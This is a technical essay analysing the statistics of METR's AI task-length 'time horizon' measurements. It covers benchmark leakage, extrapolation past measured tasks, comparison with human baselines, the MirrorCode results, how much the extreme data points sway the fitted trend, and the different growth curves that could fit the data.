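An anchor task doesn't help link two scales if every AI passes it. Its difficulty has no finite estimate, for the same reason that the ability of an AI with a perfect record has none. Such tasks can make up most of those two suites share, so counting shared tasks can overstate the strength of the link.

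A leaked anchor is worse, because it gives wrong information instead of none. On METR's scale, a task keeps its eight-hour rating after its solution appears online, since people who haven't seen the solution still need that long. But an AI that has memorised the solution gets credit for eight hours of work. This mostly distorts only that AI's score, because METR's standard method fits each AI separately. In a joint analysis like that of Ho and colleagues, the error spreads to other AIs. An AI that has memorised one benchmark looks more capable than it is, so the other benchmarks it took look harder than they are, and other AIs that did well on those benchmarks also get higher ability estimates.

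Tasks can become easier for AIs even if they never leak. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the tasks in the range that mattered most for the best AIs of late 2025 were security puzzles and machine-learning jobs, and that OpenAI had openly trained its Codex AIs in such skills. The range had only 14 tasks, so passing one or two more would lengthen a horizon noticeably. The paper does not accuse companies of training for METR's chart, and an AI that has learned security work really is better at it. But security puzzles then work less well as anchors, because they have become easier relative to other tasks of the same length. Kwa sees no easy way around this, because companies can train AIs on anything that a computer can grade. To write gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance, METR would have to make them more realistic than the companies' training tasks.

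Keeping tasks private prevents leaks, but AIs can still become too capable for them. Within weeks of TH1.1's release, METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described the suite as nearly saturated. To link TH1.1 to a harder suite, METR needs tasks that the best AIs sometimes pass and sometimes fail. In TH1.1 these are increasingly the longest tasks, and METR has estimated, not measured, how long most of those take humans.

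## Estimates beyond the longest timed task

TH1.1 stops at 30 hours, and METR estimated most of the human times in TH2 rather than measuring them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that collecting just two human baselines for each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost a million dollars. Claims about longer tasks therefore usually depend on extrapolation, and a claim such as "AIs will do month-long projects by 2028" combines three extrapolations.

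Estimates beyond the longest timed task can involve three extrapolations. The first extends a single AI's success curve to longer tasks. An AI with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should pass a third of forty-hour tasks, but TH1.1 has no forty-hour tasks to check this against. The second extends the relation between human time and AI difficulty. Going from 30 hours to 300 may not make a task harder by the same amount as going from 3 hours to 30, and an error here would affect every AI's estimate. The third extends the trend in horizons to AIs that nobody has built yet. That trend could continue even if the other two extrapolations failed, because METR's straight-line fit could keep producing horizons that double regularly but no longer match the tasks AIs can do.

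### IQ scores above the published range

Psychologists have a similar problem with children who score at the top of an IQ test. In the fourth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, the highest possible score was originally 160. In 2008 the publisher, Pearson, released extended norms, scoring tables that go up to 210, for children who had earned more raw points than the old maximum required. The extended norms add no questions. They rely on the assumption that the relation between raw points and ability continues past the range where the publisher had enough children to measure it. Reading an AI's success curve past 30 hours requires a similar assumption.

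The publisher had tested 2,200 children to set the original norms. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so if they follow a normal distribution, about one child in 31,600 scores above 160. A sample of 2,200 would contain 0.07 such children on average. A score of 210 would occur once in nine trillion people, far more than have ever lived, so no survey could check it.

There is little direct evidence on the accuracy of extended scores, partly because few children get them, but research on high scores in general gives some reason for caution. In *Gifted Today but Not Tomorrow?* (2006), Lohman and Korb found that most children who score in the top few percent do not keep that rank for more than a year or two.

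The alternative is out-of-level testing, giving a child a test designed for older pupils. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Julian Stanley began giving the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission test, to 12- and 13-year-olds who had done extremely well on tests for their own age. Their scores spread out again. In *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) followed almost 2,000 people in the top 1% for 20 years and found that differences between their scores at age 13 helped to predict who would later earn doctorates and patents.

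Out-of-level testing assumes that the harder test measures the same ability in younger children. This may be false, since a problem that is routine for a 17-year-old who has studied algebra may take ingenuity from a 12-year-old who hasn't. The test can still rank the 12-year-olds well, but the same score may mean something different at the two ages.

Giving AIs longer tasks is the equivalent of out-of-level testing. The evidence from schools favours this over extending a curve fitted to shorter tasks, although week-long tasks may not test quite the same ability as hour-long ones.

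### A 99% horizon

Some extrapolations go beyond the data even at lengths where METR has many tasks. For the AI with a 12-hour horizon, the logistic and Weibull curves give 99% horizons of 20 and 8 seconds. METR has dozens of tasks of about that length, but too few to measure a 1% failure rate. Such high reliability matters in practice. In METR's January 2026 list of limitations, Kwa says some tasks are only worth automating at success rates above 98%, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot.

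Kwa's estimate of 300 tasks for each range of lengths agrees with a simple calculation. An AI that fails 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 unrelated tasks in a row, so a perfect record on 300 tasks is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that an AI succeeds more than 99% of the time. A few failures make the result less clear. An AI with a true success rate of 98% would still have about a 15% chance of failing three or fewer of the 300 tasks, and three is the number of failures expected from an AI at 99%.

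Running the same tasks more often would not solve the problem, because an AI's repeated attempts at one task usually have the same result. The tasks also have to be diverse, since Kwa warns that a narrow set could miss the kind of task the AI fails at in actual use. If each range covered a fourfold increase in length, a suite of tasks lasting from one second to 30 hours would need about 2,500 tasks, eleven times as many as TH1.1 has.

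Those tasks would also have to be almost free of errors, because a few faulty ones could leave every AI without a 99% horizon. METR's current results are close to that situation. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks shorter than four minutes. This is equivalent to about two failed tasks, so its true success rate on such tasks could be from about 91% to 99.7%. METR's staff succeeded in only 95% of their attempts at SWAA tasks, so it is hard to know whether the remaining failures come from the AI or from the tasks.

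### Horizons relative to human success

People also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore argues that an AI should not need a fixed success rate of 50% or 80% at every length to count as human-level. The curve METR fitted to its human baseliners gives them a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks and, if extended, about 3% on month-long ones. The post proposes defining the horizon instead as the longest task on which an AI is at least as reliable as the baseliners.

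On a chart, this is the point where the AI's success curve crosses the human one. If the AI's horizon and slope are h and β, and the human ones are H and B, the curves cross at a task length t where

log t = (β log h − B log H)/(β − B)

The baseliners have a horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of about 0.56, while GPT-5 has a horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of about 0.84. GPT-5's curve starts higher but falls faster, so the two cross at roughly four and a half hours. GPT-5 is more reliable than the baseliners on tasks shorter than that and less reliable on longer ones.

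For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives 444 billion minutes, or about 844,000 years, although its ordinary 50% horizon is under five hours. Its slope of about 0.58 is almost the same as the baseliners', so the formula's denominator is close to zero and tiny changes in either slope change the result enormously. Rounding both slopes to two decimal places gives about four quadrillion minutes, some nine thousand times as long. At 444 billion minutes, both curves predict a success rate of around five in a million.

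The post warns readers not to take the figure literally. METR thinks its baseliners had too little incentive to finish long tasks, so the post also calculates the crossing point with a stronger human baseline, which has a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. This lowers the crossing point for Opus 4.5 to 35.9 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a shorter crossing point than Opus 4.5 with the measured baseline, at 440 minutes, but a slightly longer one with the stronger baseline, at 39.4 minutes.

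One commenter suspected that Claude's slope was flat because it did surprisingly poorly on tasks well below its horizon. The post's figures give this some support, since they show Claude doing slightly worse on short tasks than some earlier AIs. The human-relative horizon has a more extreme form of the fault that the standard fit showed in Barry's test. An AI can get a much longer horizon by failing more easy tasks, if this makes its curve as flat as the human one.

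The commenter also asked what a 50% chance of success at a year-long task would mean for a person, and whether that person would still fail if given ten years. The post's author answered that the difficulty of such tasks is unknown. People tend to imagine a long but fairly straightforward programming job, but a task that far along METR's trend might be more like proving a tricky theorem.

The author concluded that Claude had roughly caught up with METR's existing baseliners, not that it was better than well-motivated engineers. That is a reasonable reading of the data up to about a day. Comparing AIs with people is a sensible way to test whether AIs are at human level, but a crossing point far beyond the longest task depends almost entirely on the assumed shapes of the two curves. METR would learn more by paying people properly to attempt the longest tasks it already has.

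### If the relation bends after a day

METR's straight-line assumption could also fail for tasks longer than a day. Nguyen and Fithian illustrate this with a hypothetical version of their function f that follows their fitted curve up to one day and then bends.

The effect on horizons could be very large. Suppose an AI has a 30-hour horizon and its successor has twice the odds of success on every task. Up to 30 hours, the slope is 0.84, the value from Barry's shared-slope fit.

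| How fast difficulty rises after 30 hours | First AI's success on 300-hour tasks | Successor's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast as before | 2% | 45 hours |
| As fast as before | 13% | 68 hours |
| A fifth as fast as before | 40% | About 1,860 hours |

The improvement between the two AIs is the same in each row, but the successor's horizon ranges from about one work week to almost a year of full-time work. A straight-line fit to tasks of up to 30 hours would give a horizon of 68 hours in all three cases.

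Adding longer tasks to the suite would not necessarily reveal the bend if METR kept the same fit, because a straight line has one slope for the whole range and would average over the steep and flat parts. Resampling the tasks would not help either, because it changes which tasks go into the fit but not the shape of the curve. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is already invisible in METR's published horizons.

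Nguyen and Fithian propose two charts that could reveal one. The first plots each task's difficulty, estimated from the AIs' results, against its human time. Readers can compare the slope of the fitted curve with that of a reference line, which rises about 0.7 standard deviations of difficulty for each standard deviation of log human time. Where the curve is much flatter than this line, human time is a poor guide to difficulty.

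The second chart shows the AIs' predicted success on tasks of seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against their release dates. In the shared-slope fit, the spacing of the seven lines follows from the assumed straight line. With the more flexible curve, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes are close together, which shows that these tasks are about equally hard. If difficulty stopped rising after a day, the lines for one week and one month would also be close together.

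Both charts need tasks of the new lengths, accurate human times for those tasks, and AIs that pass some of them and fail others. If METR estimates that some three-day tasks take people two weeks, difficulty will seem to level off as tasks get longer, even if it doesn't.

### What a horizon of months would mean

For month-long tasks, it is unclear what METR would be estimating. Kwa notes that all the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, while most months-long tasks people do require collaboration. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do that person's whole job independently. Kwa, writing in January 2026, says there is no right answer because METR's suite had no tasks involving back-and-forth with a person.

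Making a month-long job self-contained can also change how hard it is. Suppose someone spends a month building a payroll system and regularly asks colleagues how the company handles unusual cases. Answering all those questions in the instructions makes the job shorter and easier, but nobody can do it if the answers are left out. METR could choose month-long jobs that never required colleagues, but then the horizon would only apply to an unusual kind of work.

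The problem begins with tasks much shorter than a month. A commenter on the April critique says that most tasks that take people 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained, and expects long tasks to become exponentially harder to build and less valid as a measure. The commenter adds that the horizon in its original form may eventually not be worth maintaining. METR might be able to tell whether AIs speed up research tenfold but not whether their horizon exceeds 200 hours.

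This makes it hard to interpret a trend line that passes one month. Kwa notes that METR draws its suite from a wider set of tasks that is not very well defined, so reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends.

### Evidence from single long projects

AIs have already completed some software projects that would take people weeks. The best-documented examples come from MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR and first announced in April 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 466*). The AI has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original program any number of times, and it gets documentation and some of the tests. To pass, its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the roughly one-third that are hidden.

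Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, and the one they failed was on a rarely used command. Epoch AI considers this near-perfect, but it counts as a failure under the benchmark's rule.

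A success like this is quite compatible with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. If two weeks means 80 working hours, the AI with that horizon and a slope of 0.6 should complete a two-week task 24% of the time and a 17-week task 8% of the time. The success is even weaker evidence of a longer horizon when people pick it as the most impressive result out of many attempts.

The same success is much stronger evidence about the shape of the curve. If the risk of failure were constant, as Ord first suggested, an AI with a 12-hour half-life would have only a 1% chance of completing a two-week task and practically no chance of completing a 17-week one. Either the risk declines during long tasks, or this AI's horizon on this kind of task is much longer than 12 hours.

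Results on all 25 programs are more useful than those on any one project because they include the failures. Opus 4.7 scored highest at the benchmark's launch, with 56%, but The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every AI failed on the most complex programs. Clark quotes an estimate that the leading AIs of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, completing only simpler programs such as a calendar utility. This is clear evidence of progress on long tasks. However, converting the scores into a time horizon would require human completion times, and Epoch AI's estimate for gotree alone spans three doublings.

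AIs may also have seen the original programs in training. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that the AIs succeeded on several programs where it saw no signs of it, and failed on some where it did. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, although Epoch AI can't rule out that it helps.

Code that passes its tests may still not be ready to use. In METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025), reviewers examined 15 AI-written code changes to real software projects and found that none was fit to merge as it stood. The changes that passed the human-written tests still needed an average of 26 minutes of work. MirrorCode does not check whether anyone could maintain the programs that AIs write for it.

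The kind of task matters even more than these problems do. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026) estimates that AIs' 50% horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas are around 20 times as long as on METR's suite. The author had previously expected a factor of about four. On such tasks, an AI can write tests, find errors and keep fixing them, so it can usually recover from a bad early decision.

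A reply to that post questions whether these are month-long tasks. If the original program and its tests are available, someone new to the project can pick one failing test, get it to pass and leave the rest to the next person. A large team might finish the job this way even if each person worked for only a few days. The reply therefore suggests measuring a task by how long each person would need to work on it if the number of people were unlimited. By this measure, the AIs' horizon on such tasks might be a few days or a week, not months or a year.

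The post's author broadly agrees but would cap the total labour at about 100 times what the task normally takes. The author adds that a one-week horizon would mean much more under this definition than under METR's, because many AIs could combine week-long pieces of work into something much bigger.

If the reply is right, the difficulty of MirrorCode tasks for AI increases little with the time they take a person. A larger program takes a person longer mainly because it has more parts, and each part may be no harder than those of a smaller program. In research that depends on a few good decisions, difficulty could increase much faster over the same range of task lengths. Extrapolating from either kind of task to the other would therefore give the wrong horizon, even if every success and human time were correct.

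METR has not found MirrorCode to be a simple replacement for its own long tasks. In a reply to the April critique, a METR researcher wrote that MirrorCode's tasks were not very representative of METR's existing suite, and that AIs seemed to have partially saturated the benchmark while it was still in development.

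## How much extreme points should shape the trend

The horizons at the two ends of METR's chart are the least certain. GPT-2's comes from a few dozen quick questions, some of which it could guess, and the newest AIs' horizons depend on long tasks whose human completion times METR mostly estimated. A trend line is also most sensitive to the points at its ends, so these weak measurements can have a large effect on the doubling time.

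### Leverage

METR fits its trend by ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Let x be an AI's release date in years and y the logarithm of its horizon to base 2, so that the slope of the line is the number of doublings per year. With n AIs and an average release date of x̄, define

S = Σ(x − x̄)²

The leverage of AI number i is then

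leverage = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)²/S

This is how far the line moves at that AI's release date when its own point moves by one unit. If an AI has a leverage of 0.5, doubling its horizon raises the line there by half a doubling. The leverages of all the AIs add up to 2, because a line has two parameters, and a common rule of thumb flags any point with more than twice the average. The effect on the slope is

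change in slope = (xᵢ − x̄)/S × change in yᵢ

Neither formula includes the horizons, so how much an AI's data point can change the slope of the trend line depends only on its release date and those of the other AIs. A point at exactly the average release date can raise or lower the line but can't change its slope.

### Half a second or three seconds

In METR's January 2026 list of limitations, Kwa argues that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, because the slope of the trend is similar either way. The two figures differ by a factor of six, or 2.6 doublings. The argument can be tested by applying the formulas to the horizons that METR and Kwa et al. give for eleven AIs on TH1.

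| AI | Released | 50% horizon | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 0.53 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 9 minutes | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes | 0.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes | 0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 29 minutes | 0.14 |
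| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 0.16 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | 0.17 |

A line through these points has a doubling time of 203 days, close to METR's 207, and like METR's, it reaches a horizon of one working month in mid-2029. GPT-2 and o3 are at opposite ends of the chart, but GPT-2 has three times the leverage because it has no close neighbours. Most of the AIs came out in 2024 and 2025, near o3.

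Each doubling of GPT-2's horizon lowers the trend's slope by 0.10 doublings per year. The doubling time is 182 days if GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds and 210 days if it is 3 seconds. Leaving GPT-2 out gives 193 days. All three estimates lie inside METR's 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Raising GPT-2's horizon from 0.5 to 3 seconds moves the forecast for month-long tasks by about eight months, from late 2028 to August 2029. Kwa's argument holds up well for forecasts three or four years ahead.

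Whether progress has sped up depends on the estimate of GPT-2's horizon. The eight AIs from GPT-4 onwards have a doubling time of 178 days on their own. If GPT-2's horizon was half a second, the long-run doubling time is 182 days, so there is little sign of a speed-up by April 2025. At one second, the long-run figure is 192 days, and at three seconds it is 18% longer than the recent one. The corrections for guessing and reading time both point towards the shorter end of this range.

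### The same kind of error over two years

Claude Opus 4.6 is the extreme point at the other end. Cotra quotes an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for it, which spans 3.6 doublings. Many readers care most about recent progress and would start the trend in 2024. That fit can use the last six AIs in the table plus GPT-5 (August 2025, 137 minutes), Opus 4.5 (November 2025, 293 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026, 719 minutes). The last two horizons come from TH1.1 and the others from TH1, which may affect the doubling time but doesn't affect the leverages. The line fitted to these nine points has a doubling time of 112 days.

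| Horizon that changes | AIs in the fit | Doubling time at the low value | Doubling time at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.5 to 3 seconds | 2019 to April 2025 | 182 days | 210 days |
| Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours | 2019 to February 2026 | 191 days | 178 days |
| Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours | 2024 to February 2026 | 126 days | 91 days |

Moving Opus 4.6's horizon from the bottom of its interval to the top changes the doubling time by only 13 days in the long fit, but in the short fit it raises growth from sevenfold to sixteenfold per year. Doubling the model's horizon raises the slope by 0.04 doublings per year in the long fit and by 0.32 in the short one.

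The reason is easiest to see with evenly spaced release dates. For n AIs spread over T years, one doubling added to the last AI's horizon changes the slope by

6(n − 1)/(n(n + 1)T)

Suppose a least-squares trend line is fitted to the time horizons of ten AIs released at even intervals, measured in doublings. An error of one doubling in the first or last AI's time horizon changes the slope by about 0.08 doublings per year if the releases span six years, and by about 0.25 if they span two. The effect is three times as large because the same number of AIs covers a third of the time.

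The earliest points in a short fit need as much care as the latest. GPT-4o has a leverage of 0.34 in the fit from 2024, not far below the 0.40 of Opus 4.6. Its nine-minute horizon lies in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where horizons are hard to measure. If that horizon were wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the doubling time could be anywhere from 103 to 123 days. Errors of this size do occur, as when METR's horizon for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from about nine minutes on TH1 to four on TH1.1. A drop like that near the start of a fit makes later growth look faster, which helps explain why TH1.1 shortened the doubling time even though Opus 4.5's horizon hardly changed.

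Fits to a single year are even less reliable. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), ryan_greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Kwa and colleagues had estimated 143 days for AIs from 2024 on the same suite. Greenblatt's figure for 2024 is more than a quarter longer than theirs, and a small error can produce such a difference. If five AIs are spread evenly over one year, an error of one doubling in the last AI's result changes the slope by 0.8 doublings per year, when the slope itself is only two or two and a half.

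### Errors that AIs share

These calculations change one AI's horizon and hold the others fixed. In practice, the errors in the horizon estimates are correlated because METR tests all the AIs on the same tasks.

An error that raises every y by the same amount has no effect on the slope, because the deviations x − x̄ add up to zero. Suppose that each horizon has an error with standard deviation s, and that any two AIs' errors have a correlation of ρ. The standard error of the slope is then

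s√((1 − ρ)/S)

A correlation of 0.5 between the errors in different models' horizons makes the standard error of the trend's slope 29% smaller than it would be with independent errors. This is the mathematical basis for METR's greater confidence in the trend than in any one horizon.

The formula assumes that errors are equally correlated for every pair of AIs, but that can't be true of METR's suite. Opus 4.6's errors have a lot in common with Opus 4.5's but little with GPT-2's, because GPT-2's horizon comes from SWAA and Opus 4.6's comes mostly from tasks that take many hours. An error shared by neighbours at one end of the chart tilts the line more than an error in only one of them. In the fit from 2024, if only Opus 4.6's horizon were too long by a factor of two, the true doubling time would be 124 days instead of 112. If the horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were also twice as long as they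 should be, it would be 143 days.

Kwa credits a version of this worry to Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR. Most of the longest tasks have no baselines, so if METR has systematically misjudged their lengths, it may also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. Kwa thinks such errors would have little effect on the long-run doubling time because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13 doublings. If human times drifted by a factor of two over that range, the doubling time would change by about 8%. ErnestScribbler likewise found that no variation in the treatment of human times changed it by as much as 10%. But GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 are only 6.3 doublings apart, and the same drift over that range would change the recent doubling time by 16%.

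### Four ways to treat the extremes

An analyst who distrusts the extreme points can weight them the same as the others, give them less weight, treat them as lower limits, or leave them out.

METR gives extreme points the same weight as other points when it fits the trend. Equal weighting has much in its favour because the points at the ends of the chart carry most of the information about the slope. A noisy horizon estimate is not necessarily biased, and removing its influence would also discard what it shows about growth. The drawback is that a horizon whose uncertainty interval spans a factor of twelve counts as much as one whose interval spans a factor of four.

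Weighting by precision gives each AI a weight of one divided by the variance of its estimate, so AIs with less certain estimates count for less. If the older AIs have intervals of a factor of two in each direction, which METR describes as typical, then Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each get about a third of the usual weight. With these weights, the doubling time since 2024 rises from 112 to 115 days, and the range produced by Opus 4.6's interval narrows from 91–126 days to 101–123 days. Kwa and colleagues tried weighted fits in 2025 and found they made little difference to the trend.

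The weights are only as reliable as the intervals. The misleadingly narrow interval for Claude Mythos Preview, from 8.5 to 55 hours, would give it 1.8 times the weight of Opus 4.6, although METR considers the measurement unreliable. The AIs also scatter around the trend because some releases are better than others. Adding the variance from that scatter to each AI's measurement variance makes the weights more equal.

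The third treatment takes METR's wording for Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", literally. The horizon becomes a censored observation, and the fit uses the probability that the true value is above 16 hours, as in the Tobit model. This uses what METR knows without relying on a number it distrusts. However, measurements get worse gradually as they approach 16 hours, while this treatment imposes a sharp cutoff there, counting an AI measured at 15 hours as exact and one measured at 17 as almost unknown. The result also depends on assuming that horizons are normally distributed around the trend line, and a dozen AIs are too few to check this.

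Censoring is at least much safer than recording such AIs at the limit. Suppose ten AIs are released four months apart, each with twice the horizon of the one before, and the last three are beyond the limit. If an analyst records all three at the limit, the estimated doubling time is five and a half months instead of four.

The simplest option is to leave the extremes out. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether AI will lead companies to write their own software, omits every AI with a horizon above 16 hours and describes this as METR's fitting rule. METR's results page has a warning with the same threshold but gives no rule about excluding AIs from the trend. Without those AIs, the paper finds a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 (95% interval 102 to 154).

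Leaving out measurements that are too high to be reliable biases the trend, because it selects AIs by their results. Suppose an AI has a true horizon of 16 hours and METR measures it as imprecisely as Opus 4.6. Half the time, the measurement would be too high and the AI would be left out of the fit. The rest of the time, its measured horizon would average only 9.6 hours. An error of that size in the last point of the fit from 2024 would lengthen the doubling time from 112 to 121 days. A cut-off by release date, such as the month in which the suite became too easy, would avoid this bias because it doesn't depend on how well any AI scored.

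Mythos Preview, an AI from April 2026, provides a small practical test of how much an extreme point shapes the trend. Malo and colleagues estimate its value at 17.4 hours, the highest on the chart. Adding that value to the fit from 2024 gives these results.

| Treatment of Mythos Preview | Doubling time since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Equal weight, at 17.4 hours | 109 days |
| Weight by precision, for all AIs | 111 days |
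| Censored at 16 hours | 108 days |
| Left out | 112 days |

The four treatments give nearly the same trend because the one AI past the limit is only slightly past it and is close to the line through the other nine, which predicts a horizon of 13 hours for April 2026. The choice would matter more if METR kept using TH1.1 while several more AIs passed 16 hours. Weighting all AIs equally would then rely on poorly supported estimates, and leaving out the AIs past the limit would remove the latest year from the trend. Censoring would then be the best of the four treatments, though a harder task suite would be better.

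The starting date affects the trend far more than the extreme points do. The line from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6 has a doubling time of 187 days, compared with 112 days for the line that starts in 2024. Studies that start at about the same time agree closely. METR's figure for TH1.1 since 2023 was 131 days, Malo and colleagues get 129 days, and Moss gets 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1) with a quite different statistical model. Kinniment and colleagues describe a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the newer suite.

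### Straight lines and curves

So far the trend has been a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues compared this exponential growth with linear and hyperbolic growth. In linear growth, the horizon gains the same number of minutes each year. In hyperbolic growth, it is proportional to 1/(T − date), so it becomes infinite at the date T. The exponential curve accounted for at least 96% of the variation, and both alternatives fitted poorly.

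In a rough check, linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves that all pass exactly through GPT-2 and o3 give very different time horizons for GPT-3.5, which was released almost halfway between the two. METR's figure for GPT-3.5 is 36 seconds. The linear curve gives 55 minutes, which is too long by a factor of more than ninety, and the exponential curve gives just under two minutes, which is too long by a factor of three. The simplest hyperbolic curve gives four seconds, which is too short by a factor of nine, and it becomes infinite less than a day after o3's release.

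Kwa and colleagues decided against more flexible curves. Two parameters already fit their data on twelve leading AIs well, so extra parameters would probably have fitted noise. They also point out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. METR says on its results page that fitting an S-shaped curve before growth has begun to slow can give very different ceilings from nearly identical data.

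The shape of a trend depends on its extreme points even more than its slope does. Take three AIs at equal intervals, with log horizons y₁, y₂ and y₃. The slope depends on y₃ − y₁, so if the first and last horizons are both too long by the same factor, the errors cancel. Acceleration is the second gain minus the first:

(y₃ − y₂) − (y₂ − y₁) = y₁ + y₃ − 2y₂

Here the two errors add up. If the horizons at both ends of the chart are too long, steady growth looks like acceleration.

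GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.6 are close enough to equally spaced to compare growth before and after GPT-3.5. The doubling time was 270 days between the first two and 139 days between the last two, so growth seems to have sped up by a factor of 1.9. That factor falls to 1.2 if GPT-2's horizon was half a second and Opus 4.6's was 5.3 hours, and rises to 2.8 if they were three seconds and 66 hours. GPT-3.5's horizon counts double because it affects both doubling times, and it lies in the gap between SWAA and HCAST, where METR has hardly any tasks. If its true horizon were 72 seconds instead of 36, the estimate of 1.2 would become a slight slowdown. Fits to all the AIs are steadier but have the same weakness.

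### Four curves that fit equally well

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, February 2026) tests how well the data can identify the shape of growth. It estimates the AIs' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend together, instead of fitting a line to horizons that have already been estimated, so uncertainty about individual AIs carries through to the forecast. Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in horizons; a quadratic curve that accelerates; a power law that can speed up or slow down; and an S-curve with a ceiling.

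All four predicted held-out results about equally well and had nearly identical errors. Their forecasts were very different.

| Growth in ability | One-month horizon (average date) | 125-year horizon (average date) | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
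| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

The S-curve almost never reaches either horizon. The other three shapes give dates that differ by less than a year for the one-month horizon and by more than two and a half years for the 125-year horizon. Moss warns that the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human times as exactly known.

Moss also fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a specific date. The fitted date was practically the same as Moss's starting assumption, so METR's results contained no information about it. The fitted power law accelerated, with no support for a slowdown. That doesn't rule out the S-curve, because its ceiling can lie above the level of every AI in the data.

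Kwa replied that METR has data back to GPT-2, and that most of these curves probably wouldn't fit the early years well. Kwa guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss then added the older AIs, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well, but the early AIs introduced a visible kink that is hard to fit with any single smooth curve.

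This makes the old AIs less useful for settling the shape of the trend than Kwa suggests. If growth changed pace once, around 2024, then GPT-2 is good evidence of the earlier pace but not of the present one. A smooth curve fitted to both periods will represent that single change as steady acceleration and project it into the future. Moss wanted to fit two straight lines with a break between them but did not.

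### Must growth become faster than exponential?

Another argument about the trend's shape doesn't depend on curve fitting. Kwa and colleagues note that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could complete every task human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50%, would have an infinite 50% horizon, since no task would be too long for it. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such an AI, growth in horizons must at some point become faster than exponential.

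The logic is sound, but it constrains only the end of the curve. Horizons could double at a steady rate for years and then jump, or they could start to accelerate now. The premise also requires more than matching human performance. An AI that did exactly as well as METR's baseliners at every task length would have a 50% horizon of only an hour and a half. No task suite could confirm an infinite horizon, because an AI with a finite horizon well beyond the longest task could also complete every task.

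Kwa and colleagues also give reasons the pace might change sooner. Training AIs to take long sequences of actions may have caused the faster growth since 2024, which could continue or turn out to be a one-off gain. Limits on computing power could slow growth, while automating AI research could speed it up. The researchers expected this automation to become substantial once horizons reached tens of hours, as those of the best AIs now have.

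The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses a parameter called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" to set how far growth in horizons departs from an exponential. Kwa notes in METR's January list that there is little data on the parameter's value. Changing it can move the group's forecast date for an AI that automates programming from 2028 to 2050.

A simplified version shows how one parameter can do so much. Suppose the next doubling takes D months, and each one after that takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

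D(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

months, or nD if r is exactly 1. Going from 12 hours to 125 working years of 2,000 hours each takes 14.3 doublings. With a first doubling of four months, the results are as follows.

| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time to a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 2.6 years |
| 5% shorter | 3.5 years |
| Equally long | 4.8 years |
| 5% longer | 6.8 years |
| 10% longer | 9.8 years |

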